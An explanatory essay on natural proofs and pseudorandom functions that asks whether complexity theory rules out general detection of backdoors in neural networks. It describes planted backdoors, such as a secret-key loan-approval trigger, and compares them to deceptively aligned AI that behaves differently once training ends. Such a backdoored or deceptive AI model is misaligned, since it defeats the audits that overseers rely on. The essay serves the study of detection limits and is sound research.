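# Natural proofs and the limits of general backdoor detection in neural networks

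## What are backdoors, detectors and pseudorandom functions?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. People check a trained network mostly by running it on some inputs and counting its mistakes. These inputs are a tiny share of the possible ones, and whoever controlled the training could have made the network behave differently on inputs the testers would never think to try. The question is whether one efficient test could determine if any given network has such hidden behaviour. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input (polynomial time).

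A result from complexity theory gives a reason to suspect that general backdoor detection is impossible. In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a broad family of tests for telling complicated functions from simple ones cannot exist if cryptographic objects called pseudorandom functions do. Whether their reasoning applies to backdoored networks depends a good deal on definitions.

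### Backdoors and clean networks

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on rare inputs and normally on almost all others. A trigger is an input, or a pattern in an input, that activates the backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a harmless example, a language model deliberately trained to switch from English to French when a short Latin phrase, the trigger, appears.

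*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a more harmful example. A bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the classifier on held-back applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that tells it how to alter a few bits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The firm can sell this service to applicants. The bank's tests miss the backdoor because applications that trigger it almost never turn up by chance. Suppose the backdoor reacts only to one setting of 40 bits. A random input then triggers it with probability 2^-40, about one in a trillion, and a bank that runs a million random tests has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it.

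Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), put the idea in a line of mathematics. Let f be the original function, g the backdoored one and t the trigger. For an input x drawn from the ordinary distribution of inputs,

Pr(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but g(t) ≠ f(t),

where ε is a small number. Here the trigger is a single input. In Goldwasser and colleagues' definition the attacker gets more: a procedure that uses the key to turn any input into a nearby one on which the classifier's answer flips. Language models need a different wording again, since their outputs are random. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a model that draws its text from one distribution when the trigger is in the prompt and from a baseline distribution when it isn't.

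A clean network is one with no backdoor, but researchers define this differently, and a detector's answer is right or wrong only relative to a stated collection of clean networks. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network clean if it was produced by honestly running a stated training algorithm. For Christiano and colleagues, the clean network is the original function f, which the attacker may pick from anywhere in an agreed class. Experimenters have to build their clean networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors (or "trojans"). The programme had false positives throughout, because a network that keeps getting one category wrong can look much like a network with a backdoor. The teams also found "natural" trojans, which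 are shortcuts that a network learns from its data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these even though nobody planted them. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes something similar in language models, which incidentally learned bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

People who worry about deceptive AI systems study backdoors because a system that behaved well in training, and badly once it saw clues that training was over, would be like a model with a trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains this comparison. The analogy is imperfect because ordinary training would have produced the deceptive system without an adversary, and because its trigger would depend on the system's own reasoning, whereas ARC's theorems assume a trigger chosen at random.

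### Detectors and their errors

A detector is an algorithm that labels a network "clean" or "backdoored". Its false positive rate is the share of clean networks that it labels backdoored, and its false negative rate is the share of backdoored networks that it labels clean. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that labels every network backdoored has no false negatives but a false positive rate of 100%.

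Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% scans 10,000 networks. If half of them have backdoors, as in the TrojAI collection, it correctly flags 4,500 and wrongly flags 250, so about 95% of the networks it flags have backdoors. If only 100 have backdoors, which seems closer to what somebody scanning a public repository would face, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495, so the share falls to about 15%.

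Theorists avoid this dependence on the mix by using a test's advantage, which is the difference between its acceptance probabilities on the two distributions it is meant to tell apart. The detector above says "backdoored" with probability 0.90 on backdoored networks and 0.05 on clean ones, so its advantage is 0.85. A detector that tosses a coin has advantage 0. In theorems, a backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has negligible advantage, meaning that as the problem size n grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n.

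### Four different tasks

"Detecting backdoors" can mean several jobs, and a proof that one of them is impossible may leave the others untouched.

Detection, in the strict sense, means that the defender gets a network but no suspicious input, and must decide whether the network has a backdoor.

Finding a trigger means producing an input that activates the backdoor. A trigger is good evidence of a backdoor, but Reese and colleagues warn that even networks without backdoors have adversarial examples, which are inputs found by a search after training that make the network err, and that these can be hard to tell apart from triggers. Detecting a backdoor, however, doesn't always reveal its trigger. In one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, the attacker adds a component to the network that checks for a digital signature hidden in the input. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable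 Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that an auditor inspecting the model might well notice the tampering but would still be unable to find a trigger.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, also distinguishes eliciting one trigger from reconstructing the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The difference hardly matters if the rule is "contains this word", but a rule such as "written in this style" allows endless triggers, so blocking one achieves little. What the defender knows at the start also matters. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the bad behaviour is known and look for the circumstances that cause it; their methods work on toy backdoors but fail in more realistic settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not assume that the defender knows either the trigger or the behaviour.

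Christiano and colleagues study a defender who decides whether each input is a trigger when it arrives, rather than judging the network in advance. ARC calls this dynamic detection, as opposed to static detection. It helps the defender because the bank need not search through a trillion possible settings of 40 bits if the dishonest applicant has just supplied the one that matters. Christiano and colleagues chose this problem because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that static detection can be infeasible.

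Removal means altering the network so that the backdoor stops working. In Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, compared it to hand sanitizer, which people can use without knowing whether their hands are dirty. But Reese and colleagues say that trying to remove a backdoor always reduces accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the network was clean, and doesn't guarantee that the whole backdoor is gone. A good removal method also doesn't automatically provide a detector. Comparing the network before and after cleaning may not reveal a backdoor, because the two versions may behave differently only on rare inputs, and the difficulty of finding such inputs is what made detection hard in the first place.

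### What the defender can see

A defender with black-box access can only choose inputs to the network and read its outputs. A defender with white-box access can also read the network's full description, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues note that these terms refer here to the detector's power, while much of the literature uses them for the attacker's. Anyone who has the weights can run the network, so white-box access includes black-box access. An impossibility theorem against white-box detectors is therefore stronger than one against black-box detectors.

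The difference also matters in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs the model's files, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists as a limitation that it does not work on proprietary models that customers can reach only through an online interface. White-box access also varies from one setting to another. Kaneko's defender sees the weights, the system prompt and the configuration data, and knows the training procedure except for the secret trigger rule. The defenders in TrojAI received finished models and had no control over the training.

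### Truth tables and circuits

To prove anything about all possible detectors, theorists strip a network down to a Boolean function, which takes n bits and returns one bit. A loan classifier fits this mould once its input is written in binary: the output is 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". The truth table of a Boolean function is the list of all its 2^n outputs. Here is the case n = 3 for the majority function, which returns 1 when at least two of its inputs are 1, beside a copy with one output changed:

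| Input | Majority | Majority, changed at 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

Read downwards, the truth tables are 00010111 and 00010011. The right-hand column is a small example of a backdoor, with 101 as its trigger, although one input in eight is not rare. A trigger can be rarer when the function has more input bits, but the truth table is then harder to write down. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so the truth table of a function on such images has 2^784 entries (a 237-digit number), too many for anyone to read.

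A Boolean circuit computes its output from its input bits through a network of gates, each performing a simple operation such as AND, OR or NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Majority on three bits takes five two-input gates: an AND for each of the three pairs of inputs, then two ORs. Adding a backdoor that flips the output on one particular n-bit input takes at most about 2n gates to recognise that input and a handful more to flip the output, so a backdoored version of a small circuit is still small.

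P/poly is the class of function families computed by circuits of polynomial size, with one circuit for each input length n and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all Boolean functions on n bits need circuits with around 2^n/n gates, far more than P/poly allows. Neural networks of reasonable size are in P/poly, since a computer stores their weights to finite precision and does its arithmetic with gates.

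TC0 is a smaller class that more closely resembles a shallow network. Its circuits have polynomial size and constant depth, so the number of layers stays fixed as n grows. They may use threshold gates as well as AND, OR and NOT. A threshold gate adds up its inputs, possibly with weights, and returns 1 if the total reaches a set value, much as an artificial neuron does. For example, a single threshold gate can compute the majority of three bits by checking whether their sum reaches 2.

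### One-way functions and pseudorandomness

The cryptographic ideas all concern things that are easy to do but hard to undo or recognise. The definitions here follow Kogan's *Lecture 2* (2019), notes for a Stanford cryptography course.

A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to invert on average. Suppose we pick a random x and give an adversary f(x). The adversary wins by finding any input that gives the same output, and f is one-way if every efficient adversary wins with only negligible probability. Multiplying large primes is a plausible candidate, because inverting it means factoring the product.

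A pseudorandom generator (PRG) is an efficient function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one with more than negligible advantage. A PRG that turns 128 bits into 256 can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 256-bit strings, so a test with unlimited time could recognize its outputs by trying every seed.

A pseudorandom function (PRF) extends this from strings to whole functions. It is an efficient function F(k, x) of a secret key k and an input x. The definition takes the form of a game in which a challenger tosses a coin, and on heads picks a random key k and answers every query x with F(k, x). On tails the challenger picks a completely random function and answers with that. The adversary makes as many queries as its running time allows and then guesses how the coin fell. F is a PRF if every efficient adversary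 has negligible advantage. (Kogan measures advantage in this game by how far the chance of a correct guess lies from one half, which is exactly half the difference in acceptance probabilities. Nothing turns on the factor of two.)

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build a PRF from any generator G that doubles the length of its seed. Let G0 be the left half of G's output and G1 the right half. To evaluate the PRF, we start with the key k and go through the input bit by bit, applying G0 for each 0 and G1 for each 1, so the input 101 gives G1(G0(G1(k))). The key is the root of a binary tree with 2^n leaves, one for each n-bit input, and computing any one leaf takes only n steps. Keeping a single bit from each leaf gives a Boolean function whose truth table has 2^n entries, all determined by one short key.

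The proof that this works uses a hybrid argument, a common technique in cryptography for showing that two distributions are indistinguishable. It connects them through a chain of intermediate distributions, each differing from its neighbour by one small replacement, such as a truly random string in place of a generator's output. If a test could distinguish the two ends of a chain of m links with advantage ε, it would distinguish some pair of neighbours with advantage at least ε/m. When ε is non-negligible and m is polynomial, ε/m is also non-negligible, so the test would break the generator.

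If one-way functions, pseudorandom generators or PRFs exist, then all three do. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved the difficult step, that one-way functions yield generators. The tree construction then turns generators into PRFs. Getting a one-way function from either of the other two is much easier. Nobody has proved that any of the three exists, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Cryptographers therefore assume that they exist and build on candidates that have withstood attack.

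The adversary in this game can make queries but never sees the key. Anyone with the key could compute F(k, x) for a few inputs and compare the results with the answers to tell whether they came from F or a random function. Pseudorandomness alone therefore protects only against adversaries with black-box access. Hiding a backdoor's secret in a circuit that the defender can read also requires program obfuscation.

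## What did Razborov and Rudich prove about natural proofs?

A circuit lower bound is a proof that no circuit below a certain size computes a given function. Shannon's counting argument shows that almost every function needs an enormous circuit, but it doesn't identify any of them. Complexity theorists want lower bounds for specific functions, such as SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so a proof that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits would show that P ≠ NP. Nobody has come close to proving this. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (Loff, Sherif and colleagues, June 2026) puts the best lower bound for general circuits at about 5n gates, where n is the number of input bits.

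*Natural Proofs* (Razborov and Rudich, 1999) describes the plan many researchers had for proving P ≠ NP. They would choose a measure of how irregular a function's values are, show by induction that small circuits compute only functions with a low score, and then show that SAT has a high score. The measure would also give them a test for hardness, because any function with a high score needs large circuits. Razborov and Rudich noticed that the tests in known proofs were efficient and worked for most functions as well as the one the proof was about. They then showed that if good pseudorandom generators exist, no test of this kind can separate hard functions from those with polynomial-size circuits.

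### The three conditions

Let F_n be the set of all 2^(2^n) Boolean functions on n bits, and let N = 2^n be the length of a truth table. A property consists of a subset C_n of F_n for each n. Razborov and Rudich's three conditions are as follows.

Constructivity means that an algorithm given the truth table of f can decide whether f is in C_n in time polynomial in N, which is the same as 2^O(n).

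Largeness: |C_n| ≥ 2^(−O(n)) · |F_n|. In other words, a random function has the property with probability at least 1/N^c for some constant c.

A property is useful against P/poly if any sequence of functions f_1, f_2, … with the property has super-polynomial circuit size, meaning that for every constant c, the circuit size of f_n exceeds n^c once n is large enough.

A property is natural if it is constructive and large, or if it contains a smaller property that is both. Constructivity is a loose condition. At n = 100, the test may take 2^100 steps just to read its input. Razborov and Rudich admitted that this looks odd in a theory about polynomial-size circuits, but they justified it empirically, since almost every property that people use in combinatorics satisfies the condition. The looseness also makes their theorem stronger, because it rules out slow tests as well as fast ones.

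A property can easily meet two of the three conditions. The property "needs at least ε·2^n/n gates", for a small constant ε, is large and useful, but nobody knows an efficient way to check it. The property "is SAT" is constructive, because brute force solves SAT in 2^O(n) steps, and it is useful if SAT is hard. But it is not large, because it holds for only one of the 2^(2^n) functions on n bits. A property that every function has is constructive and large, but it is not useful, because functions with small circuits have it too.

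Tell (2025) stresses in *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds* that "natural proof" has no exact definition. People use the phrase for a proof from which one can extract a natural, useful property, though the extraction can take work. For example, Roman Smolensky had proved that constant-depth circuits with gates that count modulo 3 cannot compute parity, the function that returns 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1. The obvious property in his proof is that no low-degree polynomial approximates the function f well, which nobody knows how to check efficiently. Razborov and Rudich extracted a different property, a condition on the dimension of a vector space built from f, which a computer can check by calculating the rank of a matrix. They also showed that for every f, either f or the exclusive-or of f with parity meets this condition, so at least half of all functions meet it.

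Razborov and Rudich reviewed the literature and argued that every known lower bound proof was natural except those for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates. They could not say what largeness should mean for monotone circuits because nobody had a workable definition of a random monotone function.

They also gave a general reason to expect largeness. Suppose a measure μ gives each input variable and its negation a score of at most 1, and the score of "f AND g" or "f OR g" is never more than μ(f) + μ(g). Many lower-bound proofs use measures like this. If a single function f has score t, then at least a quarter of all functions have a score of at least t/4. To see why, pick a random function g and write

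f = (g AND (NOT g XOR f)) OR (NOT g AND (g XOR f)).

Each of the four pieces, taken alone, is a uniformly random function. If more than three quarters of all functions scored below t/4, all four pieces would score below t/4 for some choice of g, and f would then score below t. So a measure that gives one hard function a score of t must give at least a quarter of all functions a score of at least t/4.

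### An example: parity and constant-depth circuits

AC0 is TC0 without threshold gates, so its circuits use only NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. In the 1980s Miklós Ajtai and, independently, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that parity is not in AC0. Andrew Yao and then Johan Håstad proved stronger lower bounds on the size of constant-depth circuits that compute parity.

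The proofs work by fixing most of the input variables at random. This greatly simplifies the circuit, because a large AND gate becomes 0 as soon as one of its inputs is 0, and a large OR gate becomes 1 as soon as one of its inputs is 1. Håstad's switching lemma states that, after a random fixing, an AND of small ORs can with high probability be rewritten as an OR of small ANDs. The new OR gates then merge with the OR gates in the layer above, and the circuit loses a level. After enough rounds, and perhaps after fixing a few more variables, the circuit computes a constant while many variables are still free. Parity is not constant while any variable is free, because flipping that variable flips the answer.

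The property behind the argument is therefore that no way of fixing all but m variables makes the function constant, where m depends on the size and depth of the circuits. With n = 10 and m = 6, there are 210 ways to choose which four variables to fix and 16 ways to set them, which gives 3,360 restrictions. Each leaves a function of six variables, whose truth table has 64 entries. For a random function, the probability that those entries are all 0 or all 1 is 2 · 2^-64 = 2^-63. The probability that this happens for at least one of the 3,360 restrictions is at most 3,360 · 2^-63, or about 4 in 10^16. Almost every function has the property, so the property is large.

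The property is also constructive. A test can go through all the restrictions, and there are at most 3^n of them, or about N^1.58, since each variable is 0, 1 or free. For n = 10, the test reads 1,024 bits and checks 3,360 blocks of 64. Razborov and Rudich pointed out that an AC0 circuit can run this test with the truth table as its input. They call such a property AC0-natural.

### From a natural property to a broken generator

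Razborov and Rudich's main theorem, Theorem 4.1, concerns generators G that turn a k-bit seed into 2k bits. The hardness of G is the smallest S for which some circuit with at most S gates distinguishes G's output from 2k random bits with advantage at least 1/S. By the theorem, if some polynomial-size generator has hardness at least 2^(k^δ) for a constant δ > 0, then no natural property is useful against P/poly. This holds even if the test for the property is a circuit designed separately for each n.

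The required hardness is greater than in the usual definition of a PRG, which considers only polynomial-time tests. The extra hardness is needed because a natural property takes an entire truth table as input. In an example from Tell, if PRFs exist at all, some with only about 2n gates are secure against polynomial-time adversaries. But no PRF with 4.99n gates can have the stronger security, because there is a natural property useful against circuits that small.

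To illustrate the proof with numbers, let the seed length be k = 10,000 and let n = k^(1/2) = 100. Suppose that G uses k² = 10^8 gates and has hardness 2^(k^0.6), which is about 2^251.

The first step is to apply the tree construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali to G, with a seed x as the key at the root and 100 levels below it. Let f_x be the function that returns the first bit of the leaf its 100-bit input leads to. A circuit for f_x needs 100 copies of G, which is about 10^10 or n^5 gates, plus a few more to choose left or right at each level. Because n is a power of k, the circuit size stays polynomial in n as k grows. If n were only about log k, the circuits would be exponential in n, and a property useful against P/poly could accept them.

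Suppose that a natural property useful against P/poly exists, and apply it to these functions. For large enough k, it must reject f_x for every seed x. Otherwise one could pick an accepted function for each of infinitely many values of k, and the resulting sequence would have both the property and polynomial-size circuits. But largeness means that the property accepts a noticeable share of all functions, say just 1/N, or 2^-100. The property is then a test that distinguishes f_x, for a random seed x, from a truly random function with advantage at least 2^-100.

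Razborov and Rudich turned this test of functions into a test of G with a hybrid argument over the nodes of the tree. The tree has 2^100 leaves and 2^100 − 1 internal nodes, which they numbered so that children come before their parents. In hybrid i, the first i nodes use G to produce their children's strings, and every other string that the function depends on is random and independent. In hybrid 0, no node uses G, so the leaves hold independent random strings and their first bits form a random truth table. In the last hybrid, every internal node uses G and only the root's string is random, which gives f_x. The test distinguishes the first hybrid from the last with an advantage of at least 2^-100, and there are fewer than 2^100 steps between them, so it distinguishes some pair of neighbouring hybrids with an advantage of at least 2^-200.

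Those neighbours differ at a single node v. In one, v's two children together hold 20,000 random bits, and in the other they hold the output of G on a random seed at v. So an attacker trying to tell whether a 20,000-bit string came from G can put its two halves at v's children, fill in the rest of the tree, write out the truth table and apply the property. The attacker doesn't need to choose the remaining random strings afresh each time, because at least one fixed choice does as well as the average and can be built into the circuit.

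Computing the truth table takes fewer than 2^134 gates. If the property's test uses N² = 2^200 gates, the whole attack uses fewer than 2^201 gates and has advantage at least 2^-200. But G was assumed to be secure against every attack that uses fewer than about 2^251 gates, so the property can't exist.

Nobody could build a circuit with 2^200 gates, so the attack matters only because it contradicts the hardness assumption. The exponents are somewhat arbitrary. With a slower test, such as one that takes N³ gates, the contradiction would appear only at a larger k. For a weaker generator, such as one with hardness 2^(k^(1/3)), we can take n to be a smaller power of k, such as k^(1/4). The attack then takes 2^O(k^(1/4)) gates, which is below the hardness for large enough k. The same argument works for hardness 2^(k^δ) with any δ > 0.

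Razborov and Rudich called natural proofs "almost self-defeating" for this reason. A natural proof that some problem is hard would also provide an algorithm for breaking pseudorandom generators, which should itself be a hard problem. The same reasoning applies to circuit classes other than P/poly. No natural property is useful against a class that contains sufficiently secure PRFs, and candidate PRFs exist even in TC0. Randomising the test doesn't help either, at least when its errors are one-sided. Williams (2012) proved in *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization* that a randomised natural property of that kind would yield a deterministic one.

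### Barriers that need no assumption

If the test is weak enough, mathematicians can prove that the required pseudorandom functions exist. Razborov and Rudich adapted a generator that Noam Nisan had built from the hardness of parity for AC0. For any fixed depth, they obtained a family of functions that AC0 tests of that depth, with size polynomial in N, cannot distinguish from random functions. Each function in the family is in AC0[2], which is AC0 with parity gates added, so no AC0-natural property is useful against AC0[2]. This explains why Razborov's and Smolensky's earlier lower bounds for circuits of this type needed something like matrix ranks, which are harder to compute than the simple test for parity.

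Avi Wigderson also showed, without any unproven assumption, that no natural proof can establish that discrete logarithms need exponential-size circuits. The discrete logarithm problem is to recover an exponent from the result of raising a given number to that power modulo a prime. It is as hard on average as in the worst case, and if it is hard, it yields a pseudorandom generator. A natural proof that it needs exponential-size circuits would imply that the generator is secure, but the property used in the proof could be used to break the generator. This contradiction rules out such a proof whether or not discrete logarithms are hard.

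Loff and colleagues studied the question for AC0 itself. Håstad showed that depth-d circuits for parity need size 2^Ω(n^(1/(d−1))). The bound is tight for parity, and as of June 2026 nobody had proved a better one for any other explicit function. Loff and colleagues reviewed the lower-bound techniques developed since Håstad's result and found that most are AC0-natural, or become so after modest changes. They could not find natural versions of a few, including a proof by Håstad, Stasys Jukna and Pavel Pudlák about a depth-3 function made of ANDs and ORs.

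They then proved that, for any depth d ≥ 7, an AC0-natural property can show that depth-d circuits need size 2^(n^ε) only if ε < 7/(d−5). For depth 20, this rules out a bound of 2^(n^(7/15)), while the switching lemma gives roughly 2^(n^(1/19)). An AC0-natural proof of a bound between these two is still possible.

Loff and colleagues built their pseudorandom functions from a generator by Luca Trevisan and Tongke Xue. The original generator used a circuit of size comparable to N to produce its N output bits. They redesigned it so that a small constant-depth circuit can compute any single output bit from its position. The security proof relies on a version of the switching lemma, which is also used to prove the best known lower bounds. The lemma therefore helps to prove that such methods can't go much further.

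These theorems restrict only tests that are themselves constant-depth circuits. Against polynomial-time tests in general, the barrier still depends on an unproved assumption.

### Ways round the barrier

A proof that SAT is hard for P/poly can still exist if the property it uses lacks largeness or constructivity. *Almost-Natural Proofs* (Chow, 2008) showed that a surprisingly small reduction in largeness is enough to avoid the barrier. The barrier still holds if a random function has the property with probability only 2^(−n^d), for any constant d. But it fails when the probability is 2^(−q(n)), for certain functions q that grow slightly faster than any polynomial.

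Chow's example applies the barrier to functions that are themselves hardness tests. Let n = 2^m, so that an n-bit string is also the truth table of a function on m bits. A function f on n bits can then serve as a hardness test for functions on m bits. Chow calls f discriminating if it returns 0 on the truth table of every function with a circuit of at most m^e gates (for a suitable constant e) and returns 1 on at least a 1/n share of all inputs. If f had polynomial-size circuits, it would be the kind of test that Theorem 4.1 rules out. So, assuming hard generators exist, discriminating functions don't have polynomial-size circuits, and the property of being discriminating separates hard functions from easy ones. An algorithm can check whether f has this property in time nearly linear in the length of f's truth table.

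Discriminating functions look almost random, because their values are free apart from the compulsory 0s and the modest quota of 1s. With m = 10 and a limit of 100 gates, Chow's estimate of the number of functions with small circuits implies that fewer than one entry in 10^47 is a compulsory 0. Salil Vadhan suggested to Chow an even simpler property, which only requires a function to agree with SAT on a small portion of its inputs. Both examples show that a small amount of structure is enough to violate largeness, but neither gives a way to prove P ≠ NP, because the argument that the property is useful assumes that something is hard.

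It is less clear whether a real lower-bound proof could exploit this. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) connects two types of generator, and the connection suggests that largeness "might be somewhat inherent" in proofs of circuit lower bounds.

Giving up constructivity looks harder. Williams studied lower bounds for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. For the standard circuit classes, including AC0, TC0 and P/poly, NEXP has problems outside the class if and only if some polynomial-time algorithm accepts the truth table of at least one function and rejects those of all functions in the class. The algorithm need only accept a function for infinitely many input lengths. Any such lower bound for NEXP therefore gives a constructive, useful property, though the property may hold for very few functions.

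Williams had earlier proved that NEXP is not contained in ACC0, which is AC0 with added gates that count modulo fixed numbers. His later theorem rules out one informal explanation of how this proof avoided the barrier, which is that the proof is non-constructive because its main algorithm is only slightly faster than brute force. The barrier may not even apply to ACC0. *Algorithms versus Circuit Lower Bounds* (2013) notes that, as far as anyone knows, a natural proof of a lower bound against ACC0 could exist.

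Williams also showed that no natural property is useful against P/poly if and only if truth tables of small circuits can replace the random bits in every exponential-time randomised algorithm that never gives a wrong answer. Secure PRFs would guarantee this condition, but it might hold even without them.

Some lower bounds have proofs that don't seem to contain a natural property. One is a theorem that Ravi Kannan proved in 1982. Such results concern much larger classes than NP, and their proofs often use diagonalization, which means constructing a function that differs from each function on a list of easy functions for at least one input. Razborov and Rudich said explicitly that their theorem has no bearing on what diagonalization or counting might achieve. Tell complains that the barrier demoralised the field more than it should have, given that ways around it were already known when it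 appeared.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that use diagonalization to show that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply numbers. The hard function is the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant of a matrix but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than any polynomial in n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that diagonalization should let both proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier.

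They don't settle anything about Boolean circuits. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. Experts disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Aaronson wrote the following day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), that one now feels "not far". Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, that he doesn't expect to live to see one. If hard generators exist, a proof of P ≠ NP that shows SAT needs super-polynomial circuits will not provide an efficient test that recognises a large share of hard functions and rejects every easy one.

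## Does their argument carry over to backdoor detectors?

A natural property and a backdoor detector do similar jobs. Williams describes the algorithm behind a natural proof as one that can tell many hard functions from all easy ones. Somebody who scans networks for backdoors wants an algorithm that can tell most clean networks from all backdoored ones. If accepting a function corresponds to passing a network as clean, Razborov and Rudich's three conditions translate like this:

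| | Natural property | Backdoor detector |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A truth table of 2^n bits | A network's description, of length polynomial in n |
| Constructivity | Runs in time polynomial in 2^n | Runs in time polynomial in n |
| Largeness | Accepts a noticeable share of all functions | Passes most clean networks |
| Usefulness | Rejects every function with small circuits | Flags every backdoored network |

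No one seems to have published a barrier to backdoor detection in these terms. The closest formal result is a theorem by Christiano and colleagues about defenders who see a possible trigger when it arrives. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender of this kind can protect all polynomial-size circuits. Known steps from cryptography combine into a barrier for defenders who have only the network. This barrier needs weaker assumptions, but it isn't quite the same as Razborov and Rudich's.

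### Where the translation fails

If a natural property useful against P/poly were applied to the truth tables of networks, it would reject both backdoored and clean ones, because every network of reasonable size has a small circuit. A natural property separates functions with small circuits from functions without them, whereas a detector has to separate two groups of functions that all have small circuits.

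For the same reason, a random function can't serve as a clean network. Consider networks with the same architecture and 6 billion weights of 16 bits each. Each takes about 10^11 bits to describe, so together they compute at most about 2^(10^11) different functions. But there are 2^(2^40), or about 2^(10^12), functions from 40 input bits to one output bit. The probability that any of these networks computes a randomly chosen one is at most about 2^(−10^12).

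Razborov and Rudich could measure largeness against the uniform distribution over all functions, which is an uncontroversial choice. Clean networks have no such obvious distribution. Monotone functions don't have one either, which is why Razborov and Rudich had to leave monotone circuits aside. Proving a theorem about detectors therefore requires first specifying which networks count as clean and how likely each one is.

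The time limits differ too. A trigger is an n-bit input, so a detector allowed 2^O(n) steps could run the network on every possible input and, if it had the original function for comparison, find every trigger. Razborov and Rudich's barrier holds even against tests this slow because the secret in their proof is a key, which can be much longer than the function's input (10,000 bits against 100 in the example above). The barrier for detectors can hold only against much faster ones, so it needs only ordinary pseudorandom generators, without the extra hardness that Razborov and Rudich had to assume.

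A detector that reads a network's description can also pass one network and flag another that computes the same function. A natural property can't distinguish between circuits in this way because it depends only on the function's truth table, which is the same for every circuit that computes the function.

One part of the translation causes no trouble, which is the step from circuits to neural networks. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, show how to replace a threshold gate with two ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron that returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let z be the gate's weighted sum minus its threshold, with whole-number weights. Then

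ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z)

is 1 when z is 0 or more and 0 when z is −1 or less, as the gate requires. For the majority of three bits, z is the number of 1s minus 2. Two 1s give z = 0 and an output of 1 − 0 = 1, while a single 1 gives z = −1 and an output of 0. AND, OR and NOT are special cases of threshold gates, so any circuit becomes a ReLU network with twice the depth and about two neurons per gate. A detector that worked on all networks would therefore work on all circuits as well.

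### Detectors that only make queries

An attacker needs no cryptography to defeat a detector that can only run the network. Suppose the attacker starts with a function f on 128 bits, picks one of the 2^128 inputs at random as the trigger, and changes f's output there. Even if the detector has a complete description of f and unlimited computation between queries, it gets the same answers f would give until it queries the trigger. Up to that point it therefore makes the same queries it would make on f, and these don't depend on where the trigger is.

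The probability that 2^60 queries include the trigger is at most 2^60/2^128 = 2^-68, or about 1 in 3 × 10^20. The detector's advantage can't exceed this probability. Making 2^60 queries would take over 36 years at a billion per second.

*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) gives the general form of this bound, which goes back to Noam Nisan. The sensitivity of a property at a function f is the number of entries in f's truth table that, if changed alone, would change whether the function has the property. A randomised algorithm that reliably decides the property by querying the function must make about as many queries as the property's sensitivity. For functions with n-bit inputs, the property "is identical to f" has sensitivity 2^n, the largest possible. Knowing the circuit's size helps little, because changing a single output barely affects the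 size. Even a quantum computer needs about 2^(n/2) queries to find out whether a function ever returns 1, which is 2^64 queries for a 128-bit input.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) uses a similar argument to conclude that no fast procedure can certify AI systems without rejecting some good ones or accepting some bad ones. The example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The classifier is acceptable if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two numbers, and n queries leave some gap at least 1/(n+1) wide where such a difference could go undetected. Agarwal applies this to every polynomial-time verifier, but the example limits only those that rely on queries, because a verifier that can read θ can simply compare it with 0.05.

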